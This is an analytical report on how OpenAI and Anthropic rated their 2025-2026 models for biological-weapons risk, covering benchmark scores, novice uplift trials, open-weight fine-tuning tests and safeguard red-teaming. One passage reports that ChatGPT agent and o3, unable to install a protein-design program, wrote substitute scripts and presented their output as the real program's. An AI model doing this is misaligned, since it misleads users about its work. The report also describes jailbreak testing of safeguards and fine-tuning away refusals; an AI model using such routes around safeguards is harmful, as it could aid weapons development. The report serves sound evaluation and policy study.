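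On 18 June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability in biology". It said that o3 was below the threshold but had early versions of the planned safeguards. It also admitted that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as expecting "some of the successors of our o3" to reach High, though the company gave no date. He was worried about novices copying threats that experts already understood, and did not think models could yet help create new ones.

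The designation came 29 days after the June post and 142 days after the first warning. All three warnings concerned the threshold OpenAI later invoked, and the last one referred to the next generation of models.

### How ChatGPT agent compared with o3

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a wider range of biological tests than the company used for o3, because OpenAI brought in SecureBio for a separate assessment. The table shows the main comparisons. For most of these tests, OpenAI used versions of the models that do not refuse requests.

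| Test | ChatGPT agent beside o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a weapon | Both above 20% at every stage | No score given |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | No higher than earlier models | 40% on average; all models above this |
| ProtocolQA, 108 short-answer questions | Highest score of any model | 42% median; all models below this |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | o3 still the highest a month later | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% by consensus; all models between the two |
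| Ten literature-search questions that o3 usually got wrong | 4 right, against o3's average of 1.5 | Experts had confirmed that the questions could be answered |

SecureBio manually compared the agent with o3, partly on questions that o3 got right no more than three times in ten. On 15 such virology questions, the agent also failed. It did better than o3 on ten very difficult biology questions that required searching the literature. If the agent had only o3's 15% chance of answering each one correctly, it would still get four or more right about 5% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real, but SecureBio had chosen questions that suited an agent with a browser.

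Another part of the comparison went wrong when the product seemed to change while SecureBio was testing the agent on pathogens and molecular biology. The agent began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. These results are weak evidence of what the agent could do when it was working properly.

The agent's results on practical tasks were mixed. It designed DNA fragments almost perfectly, but o3 could already do that. In a simulated attempt to obtain a pathogen, it got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models, but it only partly succeeded. When it could not install a protein-design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's. SecureBio had also seen o3 do this.

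SecureBio saw a clearer difference when two of its virologists spent about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from the agent. They found that it gave more accurate citations than earlier models and could combine background knowledge, experimental design and practical advice in one conversation. SecureBio concluded that on tasks needing many sources, the agent had some qualitatively new abilities useful to a malicious actor. On other tasks it was roughly at o3's level.

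OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the agent for three to five hours each. On average they rated its success at 7.7 out of 10 on the tasks they tried. They put its answers to knowledge questions at about expert level, but found it less reliable at carrying out tasks. They thought graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would benefit most, because they already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model's mistakes could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who persisted despite these difficulties.

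A separate group from the company Signature Science tested whether the model could help with new kinds of weapon, a capability that would fall under OpenAI's Critical threshold, and found no significant uplift beyond existing resources.

### The study of novices

OpenAI measured in one study how much the agent helped people without biological training. After a first wave with its own red-teamers, it hired contractors with degrees or work experience in other sciences and engineering. Everyone spent at least a day getting used to the agent, then took two one-hour quizzes with 10 to 15 long-answer questions each. They could use search engines but no AI model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other. One quiz was about making anthrax, a bacterial agent, and the other about abrin, a plant toxin. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

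| Quiz | Without an AI model | With ChatGPT agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) | +5.8 points |
| Anthrax | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) | −0.9 points |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as a Cohen's d of 0.6. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The margins of error imply a spread of about 23 points on the abrin quiz and 27 on the anthrax quiz, so a large effect would have been a gain of about 14 points on abrin and 16 on anthrax. The observed effects were about 0.26 for abrin and −0.03 for anthrax.

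OpenAI then tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6 and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Because the test was one-sided, these correspond to p-values of about 0.05 and 0.01 for the opposite test, of whether the effect was below 0.6. The study therefore gives strong evidence against a large effect on the anthrax quiz and borderline evidence against one on abrin, but it does not rule out a moderate effect. For abrin, a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +15 points.

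The study has a more basic limit as evidence about the High threshold, which concerns what the model could do without safeguards. The novices probably faced safeguards, because they used a pre-release version of the product, and the same kind of version given to OpenAI's jailbreak testers included the model's safety training and early versions of the monitoring system. OpenAI also lists the study among its tests of safeguards and cites it as evidence that users cannot piece dangerous information together bit by bit. Anthropic's participants, by contrast, used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards for up to two days and scored 38 points higher than the control group. OpenAI's threat model also assumes that an attacker would consult the model for weeks or months, and a one-hour quiz cannot show how much such a person would gain.

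### Why OpenAI changed the rating

OpenAI explained that it made the decision because it believed small gains in capability could together put a model over the threshold. ChatGPT agent had improved slightly on models that were already close to High, and "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" on its own.

This is a good reason not to compare each model only with the one before. If each release is about as capable as the last, and the developer concludes each time that nothing important has changed, a series of models can go well past a fixed threshold without any of them triggering safeguards. But the same argument makes it hard to say that OpenAI's models crossed the threshold in July. The threshold might lie between o3 and ChatGPT agent, below o3, or above both. OpenAI did not reopen o3's rating.

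The biggest change was in the standard of proof. In April, OpenAI said that o3 did not reach High. In July, it said that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, but it applied the safeguards anyway. OpenAI would have struggled to rule out High for o3, given the warning in its own April document. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by a blogger who tracks AI companies' safety claims, makes this objection. The reviewer agreed that the agent might be High, but thought that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

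By July, the agent could search, run programs and combine many sources in one task, and SecureBio found the agent's clearest gains in such tasks. After more than a year of work, OpenAI had also finished the safeguards that a High rating would require, so the rating no longer had to delay a launch. OpenAI gave only the accumulated gains as its reason for the rating, and outsiders cannot tell how much the finished safeguards influenced the decision.

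By this report's test, the designation was foreseen. The trend in scores would not have been enough to predict it, because the agent barely improved on o3 in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had given specific warnings, but it also decided the rating, and a company that expects its next model to be High is more likely to rate a doubtful case High. The warnings therefore predicted the rating well, but they are weaker evidence that the underlying ability appeared when OpenAI forecast it would.

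### GPT-5 and a rating for future models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and gave the same provisional rating to its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking. This time it said the model "remains on the cusp" of High and that it had applied the rating "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". The rating also covered a more expensive setting that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel.

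SecureBio's tests support the description of the model as close to o3. The first three rows of the table show results for the ordinary versions of both models, and the last four show results for versions trained not to refuse.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Practical molecular biology | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
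| Very difficult biology questions | 47.6% | 44.1% | Not given |
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.975 | 1.000 | Not given |
| The same, while evading order screening | 0.579 | 0.493 | Not given |
| Programming a laboratory robot to assemble DNA | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Long virology design task | 0.825 | 0.830 | Not given |

Most of the differences are small, and they don't all favor the same model. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the two models were also within a point of each other. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 remained the best model on tacit knowledge, and ChatGPT agent with browsing remained the best on ProtocolQA. OpenAI had added TroubleshootingBench, a test built from 52 unpublished laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves, so that models could not find the answers online. GPT-5 scored one point above o3 on it.

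OpenAI rated GPT-5 High largely because some later version might cross the threshold, whereas three weeks earlier it had rated ChatGPT agent High because small improvements might have taken that model over. The readiness argument for GPT-5 applies equally to every successor, so it makes High the default for the whole line. To lose the rating, a later model would need positive evidence that it was well short of the threshold. The tests in use could hardly provide this, because models already beat most experts on several of them.

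The argument also applies to smaller and faster models. It would be unsafe to assume that a smaller version of a High model falls below the threshold, because smaller models are not weaker at everything. In OpenAI's simulated cyber attacks, gpt-5-thinking-mini outperformed the full gpt-5-thinking and was the first model to complete the hardest scenario, with hints, although OpenAI still judged both to be below High for cyber. Developers often treat a smaller model as less dangerous, and Anthropic had kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 partly on that basis.

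OpenAI also changed its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to refuse requests they judged harmful, which works badly in biology because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or an attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most useful answer that was still safe, such as a general explanation without lab instructions. In SecureBio's agent tasks and long-form tests, the ordinary version of gpt-5-thinking refused every prompt.

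### The fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

In the same month, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A High rating matters more for such models than for ChatGPT, because OpenAI can monitor a model and ban users who misuse it only when the model runs on its own servers. People who run the model themselves can also train away its refusals. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether gpt-oss could reach High after an attacker had done their best to improve it.

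Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated that attacker by fine-tuning the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for harm. They assumed the attacker was an expert team with millions of dollars to spend on computing, able to continue a model's training but not to build one this good from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

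In one part of the work, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, and it almost stopped refusing without losing general ability. In the other, they trained it to use a web browser on biological problems, including finding errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory procedures. They concentrated on such errors because early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding them.

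The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the other three of OpenAI's biological tests. It scored above the expert baseline on the long-form questions about making a weapon, but remained below experts at finding faults in procedures. SecureBio's four outside tests were less reassuring, because the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

Wallace and colleagues also compared it with existing open-weight models. It was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, and significantly better than all three rivals on TroubleshootingBench. On SecureBio's tests it was 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. The researchers did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. They concluded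 that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models without substantially advancing them.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. To see whether this had made the model worse at biology, the researchers compared it with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. They found no clear difference, so reducing the data had not brought an easy gain in safety.

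OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that even after this fine-tuning, gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cyber. Unlike the decisions on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, this one ruled out a High rating, and it relied heavily on a comparison with o3. The reasoning was that if o3 was below High, a model no better than o3 must be too.

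But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a provisional High rating, although GPT-5 also performed much like o3. There were two real differences. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI rated GPT-5 partly in anticipation of later updates, which the existing gpt-oss weights would not receive. Still, OpenAI applied a looser standard to a model it could never recall than to products it could surround with safeguards. A provisional High rating for gpt-oss would probably have prevented its release, because OpenAI could not have enforced the required safeguards. The comparison with existing open models is a better defence of the release, but it supports the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, not the claim that it was below High.

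### Precaution, lateness and overstatement

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran gives the most favourable reading of the July decision. She is a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks. She thinks OpenAI was right to classify the agent as High without definitive proof, and she praises its detailed public account and use of outside testers. She leaves open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would detect a malicious user.

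The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse to help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable help with research that an attacker could also use. On difficult prompts that biologists wrote to try to defeat it, the model answered safely 88% of the time, compared with 78% for the older o4-mini. A fast classifier flagged biological content, catching 96% of it in OpenAI's tests, and a second model judged whether a flagged response was safe to show. This second model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately hard cases. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It planned to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

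If the two layers failed independently, only about 2% of the hardest dangerous requests would get past both. But a universal jailbreak might defeat both at once, so OpenAI concentrated on finding such attacks. Before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, all of which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that the system depended heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools. It still thought the agent was more resistant to attack than comparable models it had tested.

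AI Lab Watch accepted that the safeguards were moderately robust but doubted that they would stop a persistent user, who could keep looking for jailbreaks and open a new account after each ban. The reviewer was more critical of OpenAI's protection against theft of the model. OpenAI's framework requires security controls for a High model, but in the system card OpenAI described its security in general terms and did not state clearly that it had met the High standard. Outsiders could not have checked such a claim anyway, because the standard is vague. The reviewer still ranked OpenAI's work about equal to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's.

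The criticism that OpenAI acted late has good support. For three months before the agent's launch, OpenAI offered o3, which had similar scores and probably weaker safety training. The British testers began their search for universal attacks on o3, with an earlier set of safeguards. OpenAI says in its defence that o3 already had early versions of the new protections, and that the company used this period to find faults in them. That makes the delay less harmful, but it does not explain why OpenAI kept o3 below High when it could not show that o3 belonged there.

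A sceptic could argue that OpenAI's evidence did not justify its alarm, since the experts expected novices to need laboratory skill, the quizzes showed no large effect, and the scores had hardly moved. This criticism is weak against the formal decision, because OpenAI said openly that it had no definitive evidence, but stronger against some of the public statements around it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, wrote at the launch that on the basis of the company's evaluations and its experts' views "the risk is very real". The published tests showed that the agent could provide expert-level information and combine it well, but not that a novice could use the agent to make a weapon. OpenAI had said in June that it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless stand-in tasks, which would test this much more directly.

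The evidence best fits Teran's reading, subject to AI Lab Watch's qualification about timing. Wrongly withholding a High rating could do far more harm than wrongly giving one, so OpenAI did not need proof of danger to act. But that argument was just as strong in April, when OpenAI released o3 with the same warning about novices and rated it below High.

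## What outside biology tests and forecasts showed

Anthropic and OpenAI based their 2025 ratings mainly on tests they ran or paid others to run. Outside researchers compared the same generation of models with expert virologists and watched novices use the models. The models had reached expert level on written tests before Anthropic made the first designation, and years earlier than most specialists had forecast. In the laboratory, they gave novices little measurable help.

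The outside researchers had some ties to the companies. SecureBio, which made the main virology test, also assesses models for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the laboratory trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over its design.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about practical problems in virology experiments. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model. Images appear in 172 questions, so a text-only evaluation covers little more than a third of the test.

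Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must pick out every true one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

The virologists' average of about 22% makes them look worse than they are. Suppose an expert judges each statement correctly 80% of the time and a question has six statements. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets all six right only 26% of the time. A model that judges 88% of statements correctly would get 46% of such questions right, so a modest advantage on individual statements can produce a large gap in scores.

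Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 had both passed that average by April 2025. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common measures of AI risk, lists a score of about 38% for Claude Opus 4.5, released later in 2025.

Weaker models caught up with the experts too. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an open-source model that did no better than other open-source models on the VCT's text questions but roughly matched the experts. A developer therefore cannot use the expert average to decide which models need special safeguards. Beam's developer found that the five best models scored within one percentage point of each other on SecureBio's companion test about human pathogens.

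The VCT results support the developers' statements that knowledge tests could no longer rule out that their models had reached the companies' thresholds. The results don't show that a novice could do anything with the models that was impossible without them.

### What specialists had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of biological risk. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, who have strong records of accurate predictions. Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks.

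The participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then revised the estimate under thirteen scenarios for what AI models could do. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. That is a harder standard than matching the average score of individual experts, and most participants did not expect a model to meet it until after 2030.

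The institute then worked with SecureBio to check, and found that o3 already matched a group of top-performing virologists. The forecasts were at least five years too late. The institute thought models had probably also met another scenario, strong performance on long-form questions about making biological weapons.

Specialists were therefore more surprised than Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both warned in February 2025 that a biological threshold was near. The developers could test unreleased models, an advantage the specialists lacked.

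The fivefold rise in estimated risk is harder to interpret. The experts made that estimate when they thought the capability was distant, and they may have assumed that other dangerous abilities would come with it. Later in 2025, after o3 had met the standard, the institute surveyed another panel, whose median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members and used slightly different definitions, but the comparison suggests that forecasters did not think the VCT result alone justified a fivefold higher estimate.

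The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

### Two trials of novices

Two groups published trials in February 2026 that compared novices using AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both used models from mid-2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, set tasks that people could do at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had participants work in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The first four rows of the table show average scores, and the last two show the share of participants who succeeded.

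| Task | Study | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Zhang and colleagues | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| DNA fragment task, done by coding | Zhang and colleagues | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-form virology design | Zhang and colleagues | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing human cells in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 55.3% | 68.8% |
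| All three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the computer-based study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could use several models at once.

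Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tests. The exception was the long virology task, for which the researchers had given every participant the paper that the task was based on, while the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology methods, they scored 25.3% against the experts' 32.5%.

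Zhang and colleagues estimated that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a little more than threefold. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. The gain is large, although only ten people took the written tests.

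Their claim about safeguards is weaker. They found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and concluded that current protections hardly reduce dangerous use. But much of the material was not explicitly hazardous, so a well-designed safeguard might have let many of the questions through. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the only Claude model under ASL-3 at the time.

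### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the laboratory trial between 26 June and 22 August 2025. It seems to be the study Anthropic had been co-sponsoring through the Frontier Model Forum. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

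The tasks stood in for reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus used to deliver genes. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

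Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The most promising result was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates on that task fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 79.7% with models against 62.5% without.

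After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks in the trial. It estimated that AI help multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. But the group with models also got further, with more people reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

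The trial could have missed a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. With five successes in the internet group, the group with models would have needed about 13 successes, or 17%, for the difference to be statistically significant.

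Even so, the result rules out the kind of effect many specialists expected. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, taken before the results were known. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. The forecasters with strong records were closest, at 8% and 16%, but they too greatly overestimated how much models would help.

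Specialists had underestimated models on the written test and overestimated them in the laboratory. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Why written tests and laboratory work diverge

Experts write the questions in a written test, so the model gets a clear question with the relevant facts and the right technical terms. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest that their participants often lacked the knowledge to do this. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph, and those who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells. Participants with and without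 models both rated YouTube the most useful resource, perhaps because video shows physical techniques better than text.

Novices don't make full use of a model's ability, even on written tests. In the computer-based study, models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of novices who used them.

Many researchers blame the gap on novices' lack of tacit knowledge, but the trial only partly supports this explanation. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on such knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), SecureBio scientists argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only foundational laboratory skills, so governments and companies should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. The cell results fit that argument, but few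 participants completed the whole sequence, which counts against applying it to complex viruses.

Wrong advice was another cause. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models placed their first order sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations published in November 2026, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

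This is compatible with the computer-based study, where people with models did very well on a task about DNA fragments. Those people could program, and the task gave them a defined problem, whereas the laboratory participants had to turn a vague goal into such a problem themselves. A developer that tests a model only on a defined problem measures how much it could help a skilled user, which may be far more than it would help a novice.

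### What the results mean for the 2025 designations

A laboratory trial matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds more closely than a written test does. If many novices had succeeded with models and few without them, that would have been strong evidence that the models had crossed those thresholds. How much a null result shows depends on how large an effect the trial could have detected and whether the participants used the models as well as a determined attacker would.

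By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference in completing all three tasks runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the group with models. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, considers a scenario in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 points, and also proves significantly useful in a study of planning an attack. In that scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The trial suggests that a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models is unlikely, at least for novices working for eight weeks on simplified tasks.

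This evidence supports a provisional designation but not a confirmed one. The trial suggests that Opus 4 probably gave novices less practical help than the most worrying written results implied. Nobody had the trial's results when Anthropic decided in May 2025 or when OpenAI decided in July. A company that waited for them would have released several models without the extra safeguards, and the results would still not have ruled out a moderate effect.

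The trial also left out much of what the thresholds cover. It was in some ways easier than an attacker's task, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. In other ways it was harder, because they could not study outside the sessions and received only a four-hour introduction to using the models. No one with laboratory experience took part, although the experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent thought such people would benefit most.

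*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* objects that Anthropic's own uplift trials with experts are not standardised and that outsiders cannot replicate them. Active Site pre-registered its trial and published its methods, so others could repeat it with newer models. The paper also finds large gains in access to information, smaller gains in design work, and low and uncertain gains when people have to carry out a whole project.

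### Why the trial does not settle the question for later models

Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 for less than a week. They had no access to models released in 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice participants received with newer models' answers and found the newer answers more accurate. In their example, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, and a 2026 model gets both right.

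That removes one cause of the null result, but it does not show that novices would now succeed. Better advice on assembling DNA would let more people start producing the virus, but they might then fail for other reasons. Finding out how many would fail would require repeating the trial.

Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after the results came out. The median forecaster expected 7% of people with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters had all just seen the same surprising result, so they may have agreed more because of it than because of anything they knew about newer models. If 25% of people with models succeeded in a 2026 trial against 5% without, the median forecaster would put the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 at 0.7%, more than double the original estimate.

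## The next biological thresholds in 2026: Anthropic's CB-2 and OpenAI's Critical

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second biological threshold above the one they invoked in 2025, for novel weapons and for help to experts or well-funded teams. By early December 2026, neither company had said that a model had crossed its upper threshold, but both had become less sure how far away their models were. In September, Anthropic judged that its strongest model fell short "with some uncertainty". In November, OpenAI said it was beginning to prepare for a model to cross its threshold.

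### How Anthropic moved away from rule-outs

Anthropic had relied on weak tests to rule out CBRN-4, its next threshold, for Claude Opus 4. In February 2026 it adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed both the thresholds and how the company judges models against them.

*CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's definitions, describes CB-1 as close to the old CBRN-3 without the nuclear and radiological parts. CB-2 replaced CBRN-4 as the level above. In an outside review of one of Anthropic's decisions, MCNAIR describes CB-2 as a model's ability to let a well-resourced team do without the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires.

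Anthropic also changed its method, putting less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models. A new model's system card has to discuss how the model affects the last Risk Report only if the model is significantly more capable.

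This lifted the burden of proof that the 2025 policy had placed on Anthropic. Under an overall assessment, the company can say that a model probably falls short, admit that it might be wrong, and still treat the model as below the threshold. Anthropic made a designation in May 2025 because it could not rule out the capability, but it did not make one in September 2026 despite a similar degree of doubt about CB-2.

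Anthropic's designation of Opus 4 had been provisional, but the company became more definite that later models had reached the lower threshold, CB-1. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model it assessed under the new policy. Anthropic used expert red-teaming, two uplift trials (one on a virology protocol, one on a catastrophic biological scenario) and automated tests. It concluded that the model had probably crossed CB-1, because the model gave specific advice that saved even experts substantial time and could combine knowledge from different fields. By September, Anthropic was saying outright that its best model had CB-1 capabilities.

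### Mythos 5 and a narrower threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos 5, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that the model met CB-1 but not CB-2, but wrote in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

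The two statements are compatible only if CB-2 requires more than significant uplift. Anthropic spelled out such a requirement in its next Risk Report, published on 14 August and covering the period to 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews most major system cards, noted that Anthropic had replaced its simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. He objected that the new definition for novel biological weapons covered only whether a model could "substitute for the scarce human expertise" and left out every other way it might help.

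Anthropic did not claim in the report that its models could replace such experts. According to a news item on Webull, the company rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

Anthropic considered only CB-1 crossed when it released Mythos 5, but it had put protective measures in place for both thresholds, according to gentic.news. A CB-2 designation would therefore have changed the label more than the protections. However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic said it had fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse, but conceded that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

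In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but gave only vetted people and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of "functionally replacing rare expert talent". It called such talent the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Anthropic was somewhat uncertain of this judgement and kept the biological safeguards it had used for an earlier Fable model.

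The evidence came largely from exercises with people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for this decision, pointed to Anthropic's dependence on such labour-intensive evaluations. As far as MCNAIR knew, Anthropic had last introduced a new automated test for CB-2 in May, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In that test, a model had to design RNA sequences without seeing how the scoring worked. Exercises with specialists resemble the threat more closely than automated tests do, but they take time to organise, and Anthropic released four of its most capable models between June and November.

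### Expert teams with Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's largest published piece of evidence on CB-2 came with Mythos 5.2 in November. It gave expert teams up to 16 hours to work with the model on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Graders scored the teams' reports, including how feasible their plans were, and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card:

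| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score for any report so far | 3 out of 10 |
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, against 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Participants who thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | 13 of 16 (bacteriophages), 14 of 16 (rare earths) |

The time saved rose by nearly 80% over Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September. If the graders meant the same team's time, Mythos 5.2 helped people do in two working days what would otherwise have taken them three weeks. The graders estimated this figure rather than measured it, and the participants' answers are opinions about a situation they were not in. Still, both suggest a large gain in speed.

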